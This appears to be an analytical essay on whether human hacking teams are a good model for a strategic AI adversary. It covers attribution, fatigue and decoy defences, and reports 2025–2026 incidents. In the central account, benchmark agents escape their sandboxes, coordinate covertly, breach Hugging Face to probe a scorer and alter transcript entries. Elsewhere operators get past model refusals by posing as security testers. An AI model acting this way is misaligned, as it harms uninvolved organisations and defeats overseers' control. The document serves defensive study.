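# Where human hacking teams mislead as a model for a strategic AI adversary

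## What is assumed when an AI adversary is compared with a human hacking team?

An advanced persistent threat (APT) group is a skilled, organised hacking team, usually working for a state, that pursues chosen targets over months or years. Much of modern network defence developed in response to such groups, and analysts often picture a hostile AI system as another one. The comparison matters in practice because agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, as the research organisation METR reported that August.

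*Advanced persistent threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an APT as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to defenders' resistance. The entry doesn't mention people, so a capable enough AI system could meet the whole definition. But defenders also rely on traits of human teams that the definition leaves out: they sleep, reuse their tools, make mistakes and answer to a sponsor.

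### An ordinary intrusion

The 2017 intrusion at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, used ordinary methods and is well documented publicly. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reconstructs it mainly from Equifax's documents and its officials' accounts.

*Entry.* In March 2017 a US government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a common software kit for building web applications. Two days later somebody scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files, and confirmed that they could run commands there. Equifax had sent the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, and it never reached the staff responsible for the portal. A defender can see such scanning in web traffic records, and a sensor on the server may detect the break-in.

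On 13 May attackers gained access to the portal and could issue commands from it. Many intruders then install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return, and a sensor on the machine may flag it.

Attackers need a command and control (C2) channel to direct compromised machines and receive data from them. Defenders look for a machine that keeps contacting an unfamiliar address. The Equifax attackers used existing encrypted connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it let the traffic through unexamined because its digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach.

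*Spread.* The attackers found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to move from the portal's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones. Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first foothold and its move to a second machine. A typical sign of spread is an account that accesses systems it has never used before.

The attackers then ran about 9,000 database queries, far more than normal operations require, and took the data out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. The theft left traces in query logs and outgoing traffic. Other intruders alter or destroy data instead of stealing it.

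On 29 July an administrator replaced the expired certificate. Inspection resumed and revealed commands that were not part of normal operations. The dwell time, the interval between an attacker's entry and its discovery, was about 76 days.

### When the AI is the adversary

A strategic AI adversary is an AI system that itself pursues an aim its developers or users oppose, plans towards it and takes the risk of detection into account. Human hackers who use AI to write their code, or even to run most of an intrusion, do not fit this definition. They are still a human team, with the same motives and fear of arrest as before.

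*Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), from the security laboratory Irregular, makes a related distinction. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can be an attack vector, when an outsider hijacks it, or a threat actor, when it takes offensive action that nobody requested. Irregular built a simulated company to test whether agents would become threat actors. In one scenario, a user asked for a fact from a document that the agents' account could not open. No instruction mentioned hacking, but the lead agent had instructions to accept no refusals. The lead agent pressed a second agent until that agent found a flaw in the document system and gave itself administrator access.

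This is good evidence that an AI can be the actor, but weaker evidence of a strategic adversary, because the agents used forbidden means to fetch what the user had asked for. The instructions were also forceful, and in two other scenarios the user making the request was malicious. A strategic adversary would have a goal of its own and keep pursuing it while its overseers watched.

Other researchers describe that case as a kind of insider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of its training, with no outside attacker involved. The survey says that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true by definition, since the term covers only agents that behave well under testing, and it leaves open how often such agents arise. *Misaligned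 AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) starts from the ordinary notion of an insider who misuses authorised access, and reports that AI models in research settings have shown comparable conduct, including sabotage. Unlike the Equifax attackers, the AI and the employee both hold an inside position, meaning that they have legitimate access from the start and do not need to break in.

Practitioners take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Their scores ranked the study of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's writers disclose that they work for firms that sell services it recommends.

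Three more terms describe how an AI differs from a team of people. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. An instance is one running copy of the model, and many can run at once from the same weights. An episode is one run of an instance from its first instruction to its end. Afterwards, the instance keeps only what it or its operators saved elsewhere. "The AI adversary" may therefore mean one short episode, a thousand instances working in parallel, or a tendency in the weights that reappears in every copy.

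### The argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such reasoning. One thing resembles another in known respects and has some further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. Applied to network defence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human teams have a feature F.
2. A defence D works against human teams because of F.
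3. An AI adversary resembles human teams.
4. Therefore D will work against an AI adversary.

The weak point is that the resemblance can be extensive and genuine and still leave F out.

A case from Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, shows what F and D can be. On 3 March 2009 the company's response team detected an email with a malicious PDF attached. Another came the next day, with a different subject and different recipients but the same hidden backdoor. A third email, on 23 March, looked very different and exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The team still stopped it, because the sender had connected from the same internet address as on 4 March and the file carried the same backdoor. Reusing them was an operational-security mistake, which is a slip that reveals an attacker's presence, identity or methods.

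Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, built a general method on cases like this one. They split an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage, and observed that an attacker must complete all of them, so one block anywhere defeats the attempt. Defenders record what the attacker used at each stage and block it next time. Here D is the blocking of known traces and F is reuse. They explain that F holds because attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical. Whether D carries over to an AI adversary thus depends on whether the AI would also have to reuse tools and addresses to keep its intrusions economical. Even an exact match with a state group in expertise, patience and choice of targets would not settle this. Hutchins and colleagues caution that careless analysts may end up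 applying these techniques to "threat actors for which they were not designed".

Philosophers have tried to say in general which differences spoil an analogy. Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy fails when the two things differ in an essential property. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. On her account, the model became unacceptable after they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a property is essential depends on the conclusion somebody wants to draw. Paul Bartha allows for this by starting from the explanation of why the conclusion holds in the familiar case. If the new case is known to lack a feature that the explanation uses, the analogy has what he calls a critical disanalogy.

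A difference between a human team and an AI misleads only where a defence depends on a feature the AI lacks. The Equifax attackers needed valid credentials to open 48 further databases. An AI that broke in from outside would need them too, so encrypting the stored passwords would have obstructed either attacker for the same reason. (An AI with an inside position already holds some credentials, so this applies only to access beyond its own.) Analysts can estimate a human team's time zone from its hours of activity because people stop work at night, but an AI agent doesn't sleep, so its hours support no such estimate. This difference doesn't weaken password encryption, which never relied on attackers sleeping.

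Losing F removes the reason for expecting the defence D to succeed, but D might still succeed for a different reason, which somebody would have to find and test. For some other features, nobody yet knows whether the AI has a counterpart. John Maynard Keynes called these the neutral analogy. The stability of an AI's goals is one of them.

### Why analysts use the comparison anyway

Defenders can study human hacking groups through a long record of real cases, using terms that many investigators have tested. Analysts describe an attacker by its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habitual methods by which they recognise it. These methods rest on tradecraft, the practical skill in breaking in and staying unnoticed that a team gains through experience. The public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK lists each group's known TTPs. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*,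 chose five state-linked groups from it and found 30 to 50 or more usable techniques on record for each. AI adversaries have no record of comparable depth, so a defender who rejected the comparison with human teams would have to start almost from nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a misleading analogy can entrench itself, because researchers guided by it go on to produce data that fit. Balassone and colleagues' experiment could easily be misread as evidence that AI adversaries behave like human hacking teams. They instructed one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to play each of the five groups, wrote the instructions from the ATT&CK pages, and then compared the model's behaviour with the same pages. In the ten runs where the attackers succeeded, between 55 and 80 per cent of the observed techniques matched the assigned group's profile. This is a reasonable test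 of imitation, but it provides very little evidence about how an AI pursuing its own aim would behave, because the researchers had told the model to act like those groups.

### Noticing, stopping and identifying

"Catching" an intruder can mean noticing the intrusion, stopping it before it succeeds, or identifying who or what is behind it. Equifax noticed its intruders after 76 days. It blocked their addresses at once and took the portal offline the next day, but this was too late to stop them from reaching the personal data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States. Identifying them took much longer. MIT Technology Review's *The US says the Chinese military hacked Equifax. Here's how* describes a two-year investigation, and Claims Journal (2020) reported that the attorney general announced charges in February 2020, about two and a half years after the discovery. The US Department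 of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* names four members of a Chinese military research institute, though the claims against them are allegations in an indictment.

Not every defender needs all three. Hutchins and colleagues treat identification as a possible by-product, because a company can block an attacker's usual methods without knowing the attacker's name. With an AI, identification may matter more because it determines the remedy. If a person directed the agent, the police can look for that person. If the tendency behind the attack lies in the model's weights, switching off one instance leaves every other copy unchanged.

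A single difference between humans and AI can also make an attack easier to detect and the attacker harder to identify. In 8 of Balassone and colleagues' 10 runs on a simulated company network, the attacking agents took over a management tool that the defenders had installed and used it as their command channel. This behaviour was not in any of the profiles of the five groups the agents were imitating. The same model played all five, and it tended to arrive at the same solution whichever group it was playing. A defender who knew of this pattern could watch that one tool and have a fair chance of noticing an attack by any of the five, but would learn nothing about which one had got in. The evidence is limited to one model on one network, and on a second simulated network every attack failed or stalled. Identification was also difficult before AI agents, since human attackers often share off-the-shelf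 tools, as GAO points out.

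## What have intrusions run by AI agents looked like so far?

Publicly known intrusions in which an AI did most of the work date only from 2025, and people were still in charge of the first.

### GTG-1002, a human team with an AI tool

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They set up Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out the intrusions, and got past the refusals of the underlying model, Claude, by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then scouted the targets' systems, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic says that the AI did 80–90 per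 cent of the work and that people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 through activity on its service, then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The 80–90 per cent figure is the company's own estimate, and outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's logs. People chose the aim and the victims, so even if the estimate is right, the case is mainly evidence of how much of an intrusion a model can carry out once someone has given it a target.

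### How a test at OpenAI became an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had chosen it as a target.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and prove it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

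*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account from outside the two companies. Two of the three researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Of those that took part in the attack, about 95 per cent were instances of an internal research model and about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

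ExploitGym estimates that 30–40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the program cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they all drew software from the same internal store, a commercial product called Artifactory. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, and used it as a message board and shared memory. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

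The attack developed over six days (times are in UTC):

- On 8 July agents first reached the public internet, by OpenAI's account. At about 23:00 an agent with an impossible task started the main message board.
- On 9 July agents took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had placed online. They used it as a base outside OpenAI.
- On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.
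- Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00 one of them managed to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server.
- By the early morning of 12 July agents had administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system. OpenAI puts the time from that first server to this point at under 13 hours.
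- On 13 July Hugging Face cut the remaining agents off.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but it was never merged. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face writes that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The company found no tampering with the models, datasets or software packages it offers to the public.

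Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, pointed out that every destructive cloud command was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. This suggests some caution, but the agents still took credentials and created highly privileged programs on Hugging Face's machines.

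### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the compromise by linking separate signals. The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline is less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alert as they should have, and the full picture didn't emerge while the attack was running. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* differs slightly, saying that the system did link the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Either way, hours or days passed between the first useful signal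 and a human response. The main part of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which also suggests that the response was slow.

It is also unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. OpenAI credits the company with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. But Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, ended together at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before the lockout. They suspect that some outside process killed these agents, but don't know which. In the daily counts that noze reproduces, about 5,000 of the 17,600 recovered actions still fell on 12 and 13 July, so Hugging Face shut out an attack that was weaker than at its peak but still under way.

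At that point it didn't know who the attacker was. In its 16 July disclosure, it wrote that it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous agent system using an unknown model had run the whole intrusion.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in a third party's account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had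 also found OpenAI's Artifactory address during its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI recognised its own agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and only through an alert triggered on 19 July by their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. That attack played no part in the events that led to Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to identify the agents.

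Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents started leaving one another messages during training in May. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this and saw an agent gain internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, repaired the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July. It now says that the leaders responsible for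 incident response had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

OpenAI staff noticed related behaviour at least three times before the break-in, so a failure to notice was not the main problem. Each time, they treated the behaviour as a fault in a test or a flaw in one piece of software. They would probably have responded differently to an unexplained administrator account set up by a foreign intelligence service.

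### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face describes the attacker as one autonomous agent, while Wijk and colleagues count about 700. The accounts probably differ because they draw on different evidence. Hugging Face worked largely from logs retrieved from its own systems and from the outside base at Modal, which many agents shared. OpenAI's investigators had the transcripts of individual agents. A victim without access to the developer's records may be unable to tell one very busy agent from hundreds.

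The accounts also disagree about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' reasoning, which is more direct evidence of motive, and concluded that most of the agents wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already decided that their tasks had no solution to steal.

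But that evidence has weaknesses too. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that these agents made errors, and they cannot rule out that the agents misled them. The attacking agents had also altered entries in some transcripts, although the alterations the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published text, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

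### Other cases from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, all five models in a separate AISI study of cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat, in 8 to 14 per cent of runs. AISI regards these figures as a lower bound. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs involved an attack on a system other than the intended target. The Hugging Face attack was exceptional in scale, but its first step, leaving the assigned target to look for a shortcut, seems fairly common in tests.

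Anthropic and Google have also reported breaches. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this only in August, even though it had by then spent weeks examining what its agents had done. The delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case.

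### Was anything about the attack new?

Security specialists disagree about how much the Hugging Face attack should change network defence. The security company Elastic matched the attack, stage by stage, to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. One type of rule raises an alert when a program that processes uploaded data opens a command line. Others detect a process that gathers passwords and keys, or credentials used from an unfamiliar place. These rules work the same way whether a person or a model issues the commands.

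This view has a good deal of support. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) calls the sequence of steps "a classic attack pattern". In passages reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face concedes that a capable human could have found and exploited the same flaws. One of the most damaging steps relied on a configuration error at Hugging Face that gave a shared account administrator rights over several clusters, and correcting such an error would hinder any attacker.

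Still, Elastic sells the rules it recommends, and it tested its tools on a replay built from public reports and invented data. It doesn't claim the rules cover everything the agents tried.

The opposing view is that the intrusion was new because an AI carried it out, even though the techniques were familiar. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes a shift from AI-assisted hacking to operations led by AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the operator's speed and autonomy were new. Hugging Face considered the volume of activity most important. The agents tested many paths, abandoned those that failed and returned to old leads, so the few successful steps lay among thousands of unsuccessful ones. The training organisation SANS notes that each early probe was too weak on its own for staff to escalate. An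 opinion piece in SC Media argues that no human attacker could keep up such activity for days.

These two positions are mostly compatible. Elastic is probably right that its rules carry over to AI attackers, but someone still has to judge which alerts matter. Defenders set their thresholds and staffing based on how many leads they expect an attacker to pursue at once, and that expectation comes from human teams.

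It is harder to establish whether volume delayed Hugging Face. Its tools produced signals, and the known failure was in how it ranked or delivered the alert. That failure would have helped a human intruder too, just as an expired certificate helped the attackers at Equifax. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare human and AI intruders on the same network, with the same working alert system.

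"Familiar" also understates the agents' abilities. They discovered and exploited several flaws in Artifactory that its maker had not known about. Defenders therefore can't count on AI intruders being limited to published weaknesses, though human groups also use unknown flaws, as in the 2009 PowerPoint attack on Lockheed Martin. The agents differed more clearly from human groups in how they came together. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another during the tests, divided up the work and turned to a target that nobody had assigned.

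### Limits of the evidence

Most of these cases began as tests, and in the best documented one the developer had deliberately removed safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but no independent test has confirmed this. The cases are therefore good evidence of what current models can do, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

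The agents in the Hugging Face case also had a narrow goal, a passing score. Some of them set up lasting access. In an ExploitGym run in June, an agent created a permanent user account on Artifactory, and noze reports that in July the attackers built a self-restarting set of programs across eleven of Hugging Face's machines. But OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both attribute the agents' conduct to their efforts to pass the test, and neither presents lasting access as the goal. The narrow goal affected how the agents behaved towards defenders. In the reasoning about altering records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents always aimed to fool the automatic scorer, never a human investigator. They had little reason to avoid notice inside Hugging Face, and they made thousands of failed attempts there. A strategic AI adversary trying to avoid detection might make far fewer, so the July 2026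 intrusion is a poor guide to how visible such an adversary would be.

The record includes only intrusions that somebody noticed. The same is true of human hacking groups, but investigators have studied those for much longer, and old intrusions have had time to surface. The AI cases cover about a year, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies whose models or networks were involved. A company that was already looking for incidents of this kind took about two months to recognise the Medicare access. Nobody can use the known cases to estimate how many others remain undiscovered, or to judge whether those were quieter.

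## What do fatigue and working hours give away, and what happens when they are absent?

People who break into networks for a state usually do it as a job, with a start time, a lunch break and days off. Analysts have long treated those habits as evidence. Recorded Future's *Pattern of Life and Temporal Signatures of Hacker Organizations* cites Bob Gourley, a former intelligence director for the unit that defended US military networks. He recalled that the first intrusions in the Moonlight Maze campaign matched working hours in Moscow. Many other clues pointed to Russia, but the hours helped analysts decide where to look.

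### Reading an attacker's working day

An analyst can use the times of an intruder's activity to estimate where the intruder works. The victim's logs record when the intruder logged in and issued commands, and a malicious file usually carries a timestamp from when its programmer compiled it (turned the source code into a runnable program). The analyst converts these times to each candidate time zone and looks for one where the activity fits a normal working day of eight to ten hours. Weekends and national holidays can then distinguish countries that share a zone.

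Suppose a company in New York has logs from early September to mid-October. The intruder's commands arrive Monday to Friday between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, with hardly any between 04:00 and 05:00.

| Candidate zone | Active hours, local time | Quiet hour, local time |
|---|---|---|
| New York (UTC−4) | 21:00–06:00 | 00:00–01:00 |
| London (UTC+1) | 02:00–11:00 | 05:00–06:00 |
| Moscow (UTC+3) | 04:00–13:00 | 07:00–08:00 |
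| Beijing (UTC+8) | 09:00–18:00 | 12:00–13:00 |

Of the four, only Beijing time produces an office day with lunch at noon. The team might still be outside China, since Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same time, and a team one zone to either side would be starting at 08:00 or 10:00. If the commands also stop from 1 to 7 October, China becomes much more likely, because those days are its National Day holiday.

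The intruder might instead have chosen these hours to fit the victim's schedule. In the example, the intruder is active while the New York staff are at home. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* cites two security companies on the timing of ransomware attacks. Darktrace found that 76 per cent of attacks came after hours or at the weekend, and Semperis found that 72 per cent of victims were attacked outside working hours. The quiet weekends count against this explanation, since an attacker who wanted an empty office would have little reason to rest on Saturday.

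A team can fake the pattern, but some timestamps are much easier to falsify than others. IT Security Guru (2016), reporting a paper by two Kaspersky researchers, calls compile times "incredibly easy to alter". Some are wrong without any deceit. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* notes that the programming tool Borland Delphi garbles them by default. Login and command times are harder to falsify because the victim's machines record them. Attackers "are humans and cannot fake everything", as Global Security Mag's *Why Attribution of Cyber Attacks is a Puzzle* puts it. The Beijing team could appear to keep London office hours by working from 16:00 to 01:00, but everybody on the team would have to do so for months, work through the October holiday and stop for English ones.

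### The clock when an AI does the work

The ARTEX attacks of late 2026 give an idea of what analysts see when the attacker needs no sleep. ARTEX is an open-source framework, published in July 2026, in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. It began as a security testing tool, but several state groups adopted it. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes its use by a group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940. More than 151,000 password guesses failed, over 111,000 of them on Sunday 11 October. An analyst who counted every failed login equally would have concluded that the group did most of its work that Sunday.

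People still ran these campaigns, and the timing of the decisions they made themselves could still reveal their working hours. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, the human operators stepped in at a few decision points. A few decisions leave far less evidence than thousands of typed commands, and a victim may be unable to tell which actions a person approved.

When no person directs the attack, any rhythm left in its timing comes from how somebody runs the agents. A developer may launch a batch of them at a set hour, a service may limit requests per minute, and a run may end when it reaches its limit on time or computing. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began soon after OpenAI resumed its tests, and many of the agents stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face could not have worked out from these times where the attacker was, but OpenAI could have compared them with its records of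 which tests were running. Somebody may therefore need the developer's records to identify the source of an AI adversary's attack from its timing.

Timing on a scale of seconds is more useful to the victim. Storm-0940's agents made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, and the attack moved through customers' accounts in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Such regularity shows that the attack is automated, but an ordinary script can work through a list just as quickly as an AI. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to distinguish AI agents from scripts by combining timing with text planted to provoke a response from a language model. Over about three months, their decoy servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which 8 looked like the work of AI agents. AI attackers were probably much rarer then than they became in 2026.

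*Say Shibboleth* (2026) takes up the more ambitious aim of recognising which model is behind an attack, and which harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. If a human group is using a public model, this identifies the tool but not the user. It would be much more valuable against a strategic AI adversary, because defenders would need to identify the model itself.

Today's AI attackers are also unusually easy to notice. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX does not hide its activity by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warns that later ones may not make that trade. An AI that kept to someone else's office hours would lose time, but it doesn't need sleep, so the deception would be easier for it than for a human team. Activity confined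 to regular working hours is therefore becoming weaker evidence that people are behind an intrusion.

### Tired operators

Long operations tire the people who run them, and defenders may hope that tired intruders make mistakes. Some of the best public data on this fatigue come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Dykstra and Paul (2018), in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, studied staff at four NSA sites who use hacking tools to achieve specific effects on a network. Volunteers rated their tiredness and frustration on 20-point scales immediately before and after an operation. Afterwards, they also rated how mentally demanding it was and how much effort it took.

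The 126 participants returned 361 surveys. Operations lasted 5.12 hours on average, during which reported fatigue rose by 16 per cent and frustration by 12 per cent. Results did not differ significantly between the four sites. Paul and Dykstra, in *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, add that fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours.

This is good evidence that operators get tired, but it doesn't show that they become careless. The participants described their own state, and the survey didn't count mistakes or detections. Paul writes in *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* that the strain leads to errors and burnout, but Paul and Dykstra write in their slides that operators "always pull through with performance". Defenders probably lose an advantage when the attacker can't tire,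 but these studies don't show how many intrusions defenders currently detect because operators are tired.

An AI agent may have a counterpart to fatigue, because a model's performance can worsen as its context (the text of the task so far) grows. However, whoever runs the agent can replace it with a fresh instance that starts from a short summary, which takes less time than a night's sleep. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX intrusion that compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anybody detected it. That is more than eight times the length of the average NSA operation. A human team could have covered the same period in shifts, and the account does not show whether the agents worked as well at the end as at the beginning.

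### Defences built on attackers' psychology

Some defences try to confuse and frustrate attackers, usually with decoys, which are fake machines, files or passwords that legitimate users have no reason to touch. A decoy machine is called a honeypot, and a decoy credential is called a honeytoken. Any contact with a decoy is a warning to defenders, and decoys take up time that attackers could spend on real targets.

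*The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested decoys on more than 130 professional red-teamers, people whom organisations pay to test their networks by attacking them. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants about the deception, to separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of suspicion. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, reports 138 participants and describes a full-day exercise on a test network.

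*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that the decoys slowed the red-teamers, confused them and set off alerts. According to the summary of the study in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), participants who knew that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

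IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built on this work with ReSCIND, a programme planned to run for 45 months from about November 2023. ReSCIND looks for ways to induce or intensify attackers' cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) examines one such error. People who neglect base rates judge by striking details and overlook how common something is, so a network full of false leads might distract them. The researchers gave expert red-teamers a survey of their biases and then set them missions on a simulated network.

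One of the programme's contractors, Charles River Analytics, says that its own tool thwarted attackers by exploiting biases in perception and decision-making. Its experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, gave each participant two one-hour sessions. These were shorter than the five-hour operations at the NSA, so they may not show how biases affect a tired team.

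IARPA's call for proposals, the *ReSCIND BAA*, justifies the programme on the grounds that some of the most sophisticated attacks are "primarily human-driven". That premise was reasonable in 2023, but Anthropic estimates that an AI did most of the work in the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign. Models may share some human biases, since they learn from human writing. Researchers would have to test each bias separately, because a result from human red-teamers gives little reason to expect the same result from a model.

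Frustration seems especially unlikely to carry over from human hackers to an AI. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload page that didn't exist. The server refused every one, and ARTEX then opened a decoy, all within about two minutes. The attackers who targeted Hugging Face also made thousands of failed attempts without giving up.

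Failure does use up an agent's budget. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent may spend a large part of a limited budget on decoys. The NCSC advises organisations to place honeytokens partly for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. *Honeyval* (2026) tested honeypots in which a language model invents the replies, and in most pairings of honeypot and attacker, the honeypot cost less to run than the attack. Defenders might therefore make an AI's attack too expensive to continue, even though they are unlikely to discourage the attacker. This would work only if the attacker's budget is limited, and a new episode may come with a new budget.

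### AI attackers among decoys

A decoy can also mislead an attacker that feels no frustration. In *Perry* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, stole data in 2 of 10 runs on a network without decoys. It stole nothing in 10 runs with each of three decoy arrangements. Two successes are too few to show that the decoys prevented any theft, but the agent spent about 90 per cent of its commands on the decoys.

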